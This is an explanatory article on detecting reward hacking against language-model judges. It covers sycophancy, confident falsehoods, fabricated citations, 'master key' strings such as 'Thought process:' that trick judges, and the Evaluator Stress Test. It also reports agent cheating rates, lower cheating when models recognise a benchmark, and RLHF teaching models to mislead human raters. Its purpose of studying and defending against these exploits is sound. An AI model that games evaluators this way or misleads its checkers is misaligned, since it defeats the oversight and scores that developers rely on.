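# Detecting reward-hacking exploits that pass format checks in language-model judges

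## What language-model judges reward and what format checks look at

A language-model judge is a model that scores another model's responses. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because training a modern language model takes more scored responses than people could reasonably supply. The model being scored is called the policy, and developers train or select it by its scores. Training moves the policy towards whatever earns a higher score. Usually that includes better answers, but it can also include longer answers, more agreeable ones, or false ones that read well. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises in this way while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls.

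Some reward hacking is visible in the layout of the text. If bullets score well, the policy will learn to overuse them, and bullets are easy to count. A format check looks only at the form of a response, such as its length, headings, bullets or required structure, or at how the score changes when the form changes. Such checks are easy to run and work well against padding. They are much less effective against agreement with a user's mistake, confidently stated falsehoods or fabricated citations, because these can keep their high score however the text is laid out. An exploit is format-invariant if its score advantage survives changes of form, and finding one requires examining the content.

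### Kinds of judge

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the judge as a function:

$$R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the language model with parameters $\theta$, $X_n$ is the set of $n$ responses under evaluation, and $C$ is the context, which includes instructions, criteria and perhaps a few worked examples. The output $R$ may be a number, a label, a ranking or a written rationale. The judge gives the response an absolute score when $n = 1$, compares the two responses when $n = 2$, and ranks them when $n > 2$.

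The judge's context often includes a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of how to measure each. A rubric makes judgments more consistent and fixes in advance what earns points. If one criterion is "supports its claims with sources", a response with a citation earns the points, and an invented citation may earn as many as a real one unless the judge can look it up.

The context may also include a reference answer that the developer already knows to be correct. The judge then only has to decide whether the response agrees with it. Without a reference, the judge relies on what it learned about the subject in training, and if it learned little, it has to judge the response mostly by how plausible it sounds. Developers tend to have reference answers for arithmetic and trivia but not for advice, summaries and open research questions, so the judge often has no reference where plausible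 falsehoods are hardest to catch.

Comparing two responses avoids the need to define a score such as seven out of ten, but a judge that must pick a winner will pick one even when both responses are false.

A trained reward model is a different kind of judge. Instead of prompting a general model with instructions, developers collect pairs of responses, ask people which they prefer, and fit a network $r_\phi$ that turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a single number. The usual fit is the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the difference between two scores to the probability that a person prefers one response, $y_w$, over the other, $y_l$:

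$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only differences between scores matter, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself. The usual reward model also gives no rationale for an auditor to read. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that such a model reduces varied, context-dependent human values to one number. The network most easily picks up traits that regularly won approval in the training pairs, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting.

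### How the scores reach the policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The standard objective adds a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

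The first term is the average score. The second measures how far the policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. This objective has a known best solution, which multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The solution depends on a response's score but not on the reason for that score, so an exploit that outscores honest responses becomes more common. Suppose an exploit appears in 2% of the starting model's responses and scores one point above the honest ones, which all score alike. With $\beta = 0.5$, the exploit's odds grow by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and its share rises to 13%. With $\beta = 0.25$, its share rises to 53%.

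Real training only approaches this solution, and it can reinforce an exploit only after the policy happens to produce one, but it draws so many samples that the policy has many chances to do so. According to Wang and colleagues, high scores go with real quality early in training, but strong optimization later pushes the policy toward kinds of responses that were rare in the judge's training data, where the judge is least reliable. They distinguish versions of the method by the source of the score. If the reward model learned from people, the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. If an AI judge replaces the people, the target becomes one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots. A third version scores responses with a program, such as a unit test or a mathematics checker. Programs are harder to fool with persuasive writing, but one that checks only the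 final answer gives a lucky guess with invented working the same score as a sound derivation.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model. It takes pairs in which a person or a judge has marked one response as better, and trains the policy directly to minimize

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

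which amounts to making the winner more likely, and the loser less likely, relative to the starting model. A pair the judge got wrong counts exactly as much as a pair it got right. If the errors are random they partly cancel. If the judge regularly picks the response that agrees with the user, agreement is part of what separates winners from losers, and DPO fits it along with everything else. With a fixed set of pairs the policy cannot go looking for new errors during the run. It can once developers repeat the process on fresh responses.

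Best-of-N selection does not change the policy's weights. The policy writes $N$ responses to the same prompt, the judge scores them, and the user gets the top one. If the same exploit appears in 2% of responses and outscores every honest response, the chance that the winner is an exploit is the chance that at least one of the $N$ samples contains it, $1 - 0.98^N$. More sampling improves the answer when the judge is right, but here it raises the chance of returning an exploit from 28% with 16 samples to 73% with 64.

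### What counts as reward hacking

Wang and colleagues write $r^*(x,y)$ for what developers want and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the score that stands in for it, and call the difference $r^* - \tilde r$ the proxy gap. They define reward hacking as optimization that systematically shifts probability towards responses that maximize $\tilde r$ while degrading $r^*$. Read strictly, this excludes padding that does no harm. A slightly wider definition, which counts anything that raises the judge's score without raising the quality the score stands for, suits detection better. Neither definition requires intent on the part of the policy.

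One explanation is that a judge compresses many features of a response, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into one score, so very different responses can get the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument may tie. If the fabrication is easier to produce, optimization will favour it.

One taxonomy divides reward hacks into four classes. Feature-level hacks exploit surface traits; representation-level hacks include invented reasoning and memorized shortcuts; evaluator-level hacks exploit the weaknesses of a particular judge; and environment-level hacks tamper with tests, logs or tools. Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user to win approval, is classed as a feature-level hack alongside verbosity and formatting. That may be right about its origin, but it doesn't help with detection, because removing the agreement from an answer changes its content, while removing bullets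 does not.

### Five answers to one question

A user asks how many bones an adult human has and says they thought it was 300. The usual number is 206. Newborns have closer to 300, many of which fuse as the child grows. Here are five possible responses.

| Type | Response | Words | Headings and bullets | Correct number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Usually 206, not 300. A newborn has closer to 300, and many of them fuse during childhood. | 17 | 0 | Yes |
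| Padded | [Heading] Bones in the Adult Body [Bullet] Adults usually have 206 bones, not 300. [Bullet] Newborns have closer to 300. [Bullet] Many bones fuse during childhood. [Heading] Key Takeaway [Bullet] The usual adult count is 206. | 30 | 6 | Yes |
| Sycophantic | You're right, it is 300. A newborn has about the same number, and they harden during childhood. | 17 | 0 | No |
| Confidently false | Exactly 212, not 300. A newborn has closer to 300, and many of them fuse during childhood. | 17 | 0 | No |
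| Fabricated citation | Usually 206, not 300, as Marlow and Teague counted in "A Census of the Adult Skeleton" (1998). | 17 | 0 | Yes |

A 25-word limit separates the padded response from the honest one, and so does a ban on bullets in answers to one-line questions. Neither rule catches the other three responses. The confidently false response differs from the honest one by two words, and reformatting them would not reveal the difference.

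Stricter format rules would also flag good responses. A filter for responses that open with "You're right" would catch the sycophantic example, but it would also flag honest responses that open this way because the user was right, and a policy can agree without using the phrase. A filter for a title followed by a year would catch the fake citation along with real ones. (Marlow, Teague and their census are invented for this example.) These rules detect agreement and citation, which are harmless in themselves. Finding out that the user was wrong or that the paper does not exist requires information from outside the response.

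A reference answer of 206 would expose the sycophantic response and the confident falsehood, but not the fabricated citation, because that response gives the correct number. Checking for wrong answers therefore doesn't catch all three exploits. The question is also easy enough that a current judge very probably learned the figure in training and would mark 212 as wrong without a reference answer. These exploits succeed on questions the judge can't answer, and the person checking may not be able to answer them either.

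### Measuring a detector

The table below uses invented counts for 1,000 responses. A detector checked them all for exploits, and a judge separately marked each answer right or wrong.

| Cases | Positive verdict | Negative verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, responses with an exploit | 80 flagged | 20 not flagged | 100 |
| Detector, honest responses | 90 flagged | 810 not flagged | 900 |
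| Judge, wrong answers | 30 accepted | 170 rejected | 200 |
| Judge, right answers | 760 accepted | 40 rejected | 800 |

Prevalence is the share of all responses that contain an exploit, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of exploits that the detector flags, here 80 in 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged responses that contain an exploit, here 80 in 170, or about 47%.

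The false-positive rate means opposite things for a detector and a judge. A detector's positive verdict flags a response as an exploit, so its false-positive rate is the share of honest responses it flags (90 in 900, or 10%). A judge's positive verdict accepts an answer, so its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts (30 in 200, or 15%). A high rate in a detector wastes reviewers' time, while a high rate in a judge makes it easier to exploit. The two halves of the table also divide the responses differently, because an honest mistake is a wrong answer but not an exploit, while a correct answer with a fabricated citation is an exploit.

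More than half of this detector's flags are mistakes, even though its false-positive rate is only 10%, because honest responses outnumber exploits nine to one. The share of mistaken flags grows as exploits become rarer.

Current figures on how often the newest models cheat come from tests of agents, which carry out tasks with tools, rather than from written answers scored by a judge. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026, that share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

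Such rates depend heavily on the set-up. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested six frontier models and found that 33% of agents cheated in the first round after learning that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Tests can also understate how often models cheat. In a quick experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took an environment built to tempt models into cheating and added one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the earlier Fable 5.1. peralice calls the result tentative, but if it holds up, a low cheating rate on a recognizable benchmark is weak evidence of a low rate in ordinary use.

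## Running a format test and reading a clean result

The format checks that use the least compute apply a rule to a response once. A stronger check is to rewrite the response in a different format and have the judge score it again. This takes more compute but, unlike counting bullets, shows how much of a particular score depends on layout.

### Rejecting responses that contain no answer

Some responses earn full marks without answering the question. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe finding this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, after a training run collapsed. The judge, the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and replied YES or NO. During training the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the judge kept accepting them even once the model being trained wrote little more than openers such as "Thought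 process:".

They then submitted ten such strings, which they call "master keys", as responses to the questions in five test sets. Four of the strings are a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six are "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of them answers a question, so every acceptance is an error, and the judge's false-positive rate is the share of these responses it accepts.

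| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst string and test set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B, trained to resist the strings | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may do better, but anyone can repeat the test on a current judge for very little money.

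A blocklist of the ten strings would not be enough. Zhao and colleagues searched for phrases with similar meanings and found that "mental process" fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. A safer rule requires a final answer in a fixed place and rejects any response without one before the judge sees it. This stops empty responses, but a policy can still satisfy the rule with any wrong answer.

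Developers can also repair the judge. To build Master-RM-7B, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them all NO, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judge still matched GPT-4o in agreement with human graders. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt also helped. For Qwen2.5-72B, it cut the average false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended reasoning questions. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts raised the GSM8K rate to 95.5%.

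### Counting length and markup

A rule can also flag responses with too many words, headings or bullets, but good answers have these too. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) tested such rules on 1,200 examples that human raters had labelled as gaming the judge or not. Length alone had an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 0.534, where 1 is perfect. Counting bullets and headers reached 0.565, with a precision of 55.8% and a recall of 57.2%, so nearly half the flags were mistaken and more than two-fifths of the exploits were missed.

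Before setting any such limit, it helps to know how strongly the judge responds to layout. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds headings, bullets and bold text. It measured bias as the share of pairs in which the judge chose markdown minus the share in which it chose prose, on a scale from −1 to 1. The bias was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On a subset of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Some preference for markdown could be reasonable, since headings can help a reader, but most of these judges favored it more than the annotators did. Two annotators are a small sample, though that alone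 can hardly explain a gap of up to 40 points.

Testing for length bias needs a more careful design because a longer answer may be better. Soumik used two sets of pairs. The first paired a response with the same response plus filler, and the second paired a complete answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that rewards length prefers the longer response in both sets, while a judge that rewards completeness prefers it only where the cut removed content. Llama, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash favoured the filler (biases of 0.44, 0.40 and 0.24), GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version. All five chose the complete answer over the cut one at least 88% of the time. A flat penalty on length would therefore correct a bias in some judges but also penalize complete answers that the judges rightly tended to prefer.

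### Reformatting a response and judging it again

To test whether headings raised a response's score, one can change the layout, keep the content and run the judge again. Counting the headings only shows that they are there. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) reports such a test, prompted by an odd training run. Su had trained four small models on four mixtures of rewards, and 15 of the 16 runs looked normal. In the other, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with GPT-4o marking each response against a reference answer. At about step 400, its accuracy as judged by GPT-4o jumped from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions it never trained on.

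Su first checked how many responses contained the reference answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the judge, GPT-4o, accepted 31.3% of the responses, but only 6.7% contained the reference. About 85% of the accepted responses lacked it. The post does not explain why this sample gives 31.3% when the training curve reached 95%. Over five more runs on the same responses, the judge accepted an average of 33.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so it was making the same mistakes each time.

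Su then had GPT-4o add headings and bullets to the responses without changing the answers, and judged them again. Su repeated the test with GPT-5 doing the reformatting.

| Policy and question set | Accepted before | After GPT-4o reformat | After GPT-5 reformat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
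| Qwen3-4B before training, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

The table supports a weaker claim than Su's conclusion that the trained model's high scores come entirely from formatting. Reformatting took the untrained model's SimpleQA score only about half of the way from 5.3% to 31.3%. The rest may come from content, since 55% of the trained model's HotpotQA responses included an invented "Key context" section. The reformatter may also have changed more than layout. A model that can answer the question may insert the correct answer while reformatting, and the post doesn't report how often the reformatted responses matched the reference. Soumik's finding that GPT-4o was almost neutral between markdown and prose is another reason for doubt, although those judges compared two responses, while Su's graded one against a reference.

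An auditor of the policy needs to know how much of a suspect response's score depends on layout, and removing the response's structure measures this. Adding structure to plain answers measures the judge's bias instead. Su only added structure, so stripping the headings from the trained model's responses would have been the more direct test.

A reformat test also needs unchanged copies as a control, because many judges score the same text differently from one run to the next. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) changed only the blank lines, spacing or indentation of student essays that judges scored from 1 to 6. Averaged over four judges, the score matched the expected one in 35% to 52.5% of cases, depending on the change. Unchanged copies matched in only 37.5%, so these figures don't show that layout did any harm, although the paper concludes that judges handle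 paraphrases better than layout changes. In a test of yes-or-no safety judgments, unchanged copies matched in 83% of cases and reformatted ones in 72.5% to 82.5%, so reformatting may have had a small effect. With about ten items per test, none of these differences is reliable.

The rewrite must also keep the original meaning. *reWordBench* (2025), a benchmark for trained reward models, applies 28 changes meant to preserve meaning. Its prompt for paraphrases tells the rewriting model to leave the meaning completely unchanged, but the model may not comply. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which reuses the benchmark, reports large drops in accuracy but warns that the changes imitating everyday noise may not preserve meaning perfectly. If a rewrite loses a fact, the judge should lower the score, and the test then wrongly counts that drop as format bias.

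### The Evaluator Stress Test

The Evaluator Stress Test (EST) adds a check on meaning and compares the effect of changing format with that of changing content. For a single response $y$ and a judge $J$, it works as follows.

1. Score the original response.
2. Write five format variants by turning paragraphs into bullets, removing headers or changing the markup. Keep the number of tokens within 5% of the original, so that length does not affect the comparison.
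3. Write five content variants by paraphrasing the response or extracting its key information, while keeping the layout.
4. Audit each variant against the original. A model called Sentence-BERT turns both texts into vectors, whose cosine similarity must exceed 0.85. A second model must give a probability above 0.7 that each text entails the other. In summaries, more than 80% of the key entities, such as names, must also survive.
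5. Score the variants and subtract each group's average from the original score:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{fmt}}(y) = J(y) - \mathbb{E}\big[J(T_{\mathrm{fmt}}(y))\big], \qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{cnt}}(y) = J(y) - \mathbb{E}\big[J(T_{\mathrm{cnt}}(y))\big]$$

6. Compute the share of the total change that comes from format, and flag the response if it exceeds 0.6:

$$G(y) = \frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{fmt}}(y)}{\Delta_{\mathrm{fmt}}(y) + \Delta_{\mathrm{cnt}}(y) + \epsilon}$$

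Here $T_{\mathrm{fmt}}$ and $T_{\mathrm{cnt}}$ are the two kinds of rewriting, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. When both changes are positive, a $G$ above 0.6 means the format change is more than 1.5 times the content change. Akter and colleagues chose 0.6 because it gave the best F1 on a separate set of human-labelled examples, so the test needs some human labels first.

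The test relies heavily on the audits. About 94% of format variants and 92% of content variants passed. When format variants failed, the detector's false-positive rate (honest responses flagged) rose from 6.2% to 18.3%. Raising the limits to 0.90 for similarity and 0.85 for entailment cut the false-positive rate to 3.1%, but recall fell from 78.6% to 71.3%. In 23 cases, a variant passed the audits even though human raters saw its meaning drift, and EST's scores were unreliable in those cases. Most audit failures came from heavily compressed summaries.

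Akter and colleagues define content sensitivity as the change in score when content quality changes. But the content variants are paraphrases, and a paraphrase that passes the audits has kept its meaning, so its quality should be about the same. For example, a paraphrase of the false claim that adults have 212 bones still gives 212. In practice, $\Delta_{\mathrm{cnt}}$ measures how much the score depends on wording and detail, and the test never compares a false statement with a true one.

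### Three worked cases

Akter and colleagues give figures for an honest summary and for a repetitive one that relies on bullets and headers. The judge scored them 8.1 and 8.2 out of 10, while people scored them 7.9 and 5.1. The third case below is invented and uses the answer from the bone example that gives the correct number but cites a nonexistent census. Suppose reformatting this answer lowers its score by 0.02, and paraphrases that blur the citation lower it by 0.20.

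| Response | $\Delta_{\mathrm{fmt}}$ | $\Delta_{\mathrm{cnt}}$ | $G$ | Result at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest summary | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.08 / 0.23 = 0.35 | Passes |
| Format exploit | 0.31 | −0.12 | 0.31 / 0.19 = 1.63 | Flagged |
| Fabricated citation | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 / 0.22 = 0.09 | Passes |

The honest summary loses more points from paraphrasing than from a new layout, and it passes the format test. The fabricated citation passes by a wider margin because its points come from the text. Someone who reviewed responses from the highest $G$ to the lowest would reach the fabricated citation last.

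The test correctly flags the format exploit, but the value of $G$ is above 1. Akter and colleagues state that $G$ lies between 0 and 1, but it falls outside that range whenever one change is positive and the other negative. Here the paraphrases scored higher than the original, which makes the content change negative and the denominator too small. If $\Delta_{\mathrm{cnt}}$ were slightly more negative, at −0.35, the denominator would be −0.04 and $G$ would be about −7.8, so the response would pass despite the same dependence on format. Setting negative changes to zero before dividing gives $G = 1$ in both cases, so both are flagged. However, it also gives 1 when the format change is a meaningless 0.01 and the content change is zero, so the rule needs a minimum format change, set above the judge's ordinary variation.

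Akter and colleagues' results also have a sign problem. They report that in their summarization runs, format changes such as adding bullets and headers raised scores by 0.23 on average, while paraphrasing lowered them by 0.08. They interpret this as format exploitation. But by their own definition, the format change is negative when a variant scores higher than the original, and a response that gains from extra bullets had not already been rewarded for them. As in Su's experiment, adding structure mainly reveals the judge's bias.

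Anyone running the test should therefore record both changes along with $G$ and score the original several times. Both changes are calculated from the original's score, so one unusually high or low score shifts them together. If the honest summary's original score were 0.07 too low, its changes would be 0.01 and 0.08, and $G$ would fall from 0.35 to 0.11.

### How well it detects format gaming

Akter and colleagues report 78.4% precision and 72.1% recall on format gaming. Their paper also gives 78.4% as the overall precision of a different set of detectors, for agents that play games and control simulated robots. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) published that second figure in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* before the format test existed, so it is not evidence for the test.

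The overall figures for language models come from a system that combines EST with correlation tracking (watching whether judge scores and human scores drift apart) and a check for invalid reasoning. The paper gives two sets of these figures. The first has an F1 of 0.763, identical to the result for a single task and judge, summarization scored by GPT-4. The second has an F1 of 0.734, with 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall, and is safer to quote because Akter and colleagues use it to compare methods on all 1,200 examples. An F1 of 0.734 is clearly better than the 0.534 for length and 0.565 for bullets and headers, but EST accounts for only part of the improvement, since the system still reached 0.694 without it.

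The test still worked fairly well on rewrites that Akter and colleagues had not used to set the threshold, such as changes to sentence order or formality, with an F1 of 0.709. It did worse against a policy trained with a description of the detector, where precision fell to 65.9% and recall to 68.7%. The test needs ten extra judge scores per response, plus the work of writing and auditing the variants. Akter and colleagues report that the scoring takes about 0.8 seconds per response and that the whole system takes 2.1% of training time, because it checks samples at intervals rather than testing every response.

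### What a low G leaves open

Let $H(y)$ be the score that people would give the response on the judge's scale, and let $T(y)$ be the response after reformatting. The amount by which the judge overrates the original then splits into three parts:

$$J(y) - H(y) = \underbrace{J(y) - J(T(y))}_{\text{format effect}} + \underbrace{J(T(y)) - H(T(y))}_{\text{remaining error}} + \underbrace{H(T(y)) - H(y)}_{\text{change in quality}}$$

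If the reformatting was fair, the change in quality is close to zero, so a format test measures the format effect. It cannot measure the remaining error, because that requires human scores or some other way of knowing the true quality. When a judge gives credit for a fabricated citation, nearly all of the overrating is remaining error, and that error can be as large as the scale allows while $G$ stays near zero.

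Akter and colleagues do prove a bound that links $G$ to overrating. If $G$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, then on average

$$J(y) - H(y) \;\geq\; \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\,\Delta_{\mathrm{cnt}}(y) - \delta_{\mathrm{audit}}$$

where $\delta_{\mathrm{audit}}$, at most 0.15, allows for rewrites that alter the quality. The full version subtracts a further term for mistakes by the audits. The bound applies only above the threshold, so it gives no assurance about a response that passes. Even for flagged responses it is often weak. At $\tau = 0.6$ the fraction equals 1.5, so with the largest audit error the content change must exceed 0.10 before the bound implies any overrating. For the format exploit in the table, whose content change is −0.12, the bound says only that the overrating is at least −0.18, before subtracting any audit error.

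The proof also has a gap because it drops the remaining error from the sum, which is valid only if that error is zero or positive, meaning that the judge does not underrate the reformatted response. Akter and colleagues do not assume this, and it can easily be false. Suppose people would give a response 0.80 with or without its headings, while the judge gives it 0.80 with them and 0.50 without. If paraphrasing lowers the score by 0.05, then $G$ is 0.30 / 0.35, or 0.86, and the bound with no audit error implies overrating of at least 0.075. But the judge scored the original correctly and underrated the plain version. A high $G$ therefore shows that the judge responds to layout, and someone still has to read the response to find out whether it deserved its score.

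When $G$ is low, reading the response may not be enough, because the reader may not know the answer either. Akter and colleagues tested this limit with invented facts, sycophantic agreement and fabricated citations. EST alone caught between 11.7% and 18.3% of them.

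## Getting human labels that can be trusted

Those percentages, like every detection rate, come from comparing a detector's flags with human labels, so exploits that the raters missed don't count as exploits. Suppose 1,000 responses contain 100 exploits. Raters find 60 of them, and a detector flags 54 of those but none of the other 40. Its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall is 54%. A better detector that also flagged the other 40 would look worse, because each extra flag would count as a false alarm.

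Akter and colleagues set each of their 1,200 labels by majority vote among three raters, which is a common method. Voting removes many of the mistakes that raters make independently. It doesn't help when a response misleads most raters in the same way, and a policy trained on a judge's scores can learn to write such responses.

### How training changes what people accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest evidence in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and asked people to check answers from before and after training. In both of their tasks, the correct result was determined independently of those people. In the reading task, the model picks one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argues for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had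 already settled which answer is right. In the programming task, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes every test for the problem, 34 on average.

Wen and colleagues trained against three judges. For reading, they used two reward models in separate runs. One was task-specific and fitted to people's verdicts on similar answers. The other was a general model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. For programming, the judge was a program that ran only the two easiest tests, which imitates people fairly well. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the judge's verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between raters.

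Wen and colleagues hired 45 people to judge reading answers and 20 to judge programs. After a practice round, they dropped those who agreed blindly, worked carelessly or seemed to submit a chatbot's verdicts. The 35 remaining reading raters were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. The ten remaining programming raters were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The raters checked both versions of the policy on 250 questions per task. They did not know which version had written an answer, never saw the same question twice, and were paid more for correct verdicts.

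| Task and judge | Rater errors, before training | Rater errors, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific judge | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general judge | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns give the raters' false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers they accepted) on questions that both versions got wrong. Training barely improved the policies' accuracy, but raters' approval rose by 6.0 points with the task-specific judge, 9.4 with the general one and 14.3 in programming. With the task-specific judge, raters were wrong on 58.5% of two-way questions after the policy was trained, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

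If accuracy stayed exactly constant, these figures also show where the new errors came from. In programming, errors and approval rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the new errors were wrong programs that raters accepted. With the task-specific reading judge, errors rose by 15.6 points but approval rose by only 6.0, so raters must also have rejected more right answers, which would account for about 4.8 of the 15.6 points.

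Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. Raters didn't try less hard either. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both policies, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead of a flawed judge, raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less.

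Layout did little to mislead the raters. The trained reading policy produced more convincing fake statistics and quotations, and its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, while the untrained policy's were sometimes contradictory. The trained programming policy produced more tangled code, which led raters to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

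Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes, which is too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully. They did not try longer limits, so an unhurried rater might do much better. The experiment also used only small policy models from 2023, with about 7 billion parameters each. The result is still a good reason not to rely on quick spot checks, since the raters failed under those conditions.

### Confident wording hides errors

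A policy can get a false claim past a rater without inventing evidence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowd workers marked the factual errors. Hosking and colleagues also labelled 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rate.

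| Hidden instruction | Responses with factual errors, by crowd labels | By the researchers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd's error count fell as the researchers' rose. Cautious responses probably contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and claim less. The researchers' figures are based on about 60 responses per row, so each could be off by about 10 points, but that can't explain the 22-point gap on the authoritative responses.

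Hosking and colleagues told their crowd workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and paid them £0.60 per pair of responses. The median worker earned over £13 an hour, which works out at under three minutes per pair, leaving little time to search while checking both responses for seven kinds of error.

Raters also let one fault affect how they judge other qualities of a response. When Hosking and colleagues substituted a response written for a different prompt, crowd workers correctly marked it as irrelevant but also marked it as less factual, although its facts had not changed.

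### What agreement statistics show

Researchers usually defend their labels by reporting how often raters agree. Raw agreement can be misleading when one verdict is much more common, since two people who both say "no exploit" nearly every time will agree nearly every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater gave verdicts at random, at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

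In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), AI agents worked on data-modelling tasks, each with a shortcut that raises the visible test score but fails on hidden data. Two model judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, decided whether the agent had cheated in each of 1,258 runs. They agreed on 93.6% of all runs, with a kappa of 0.87. On the task whose data contained nothing to learn, they still agreed on 86.4% of runs, but Claude flagged only 11.7% and GPT 21.0%. At those rates, chance alone would produce 72.3% agreement, so kappa is 0.141 / 0.277, or about 0.51 (the paper gives 0.52).

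Kappa measures whether raters apply the instructions in the same way, but it doesn't compare their labels with the truth. Akter and colleagues report values of 0.78 to 0.81 for their three raters, using Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two raters. Hosking and colleagues found agreement of 0.64 on factual errors, using a related statistic called AC1, and described it as good, but their raters came from the same kind of crowd that later missed most of the factual errors.

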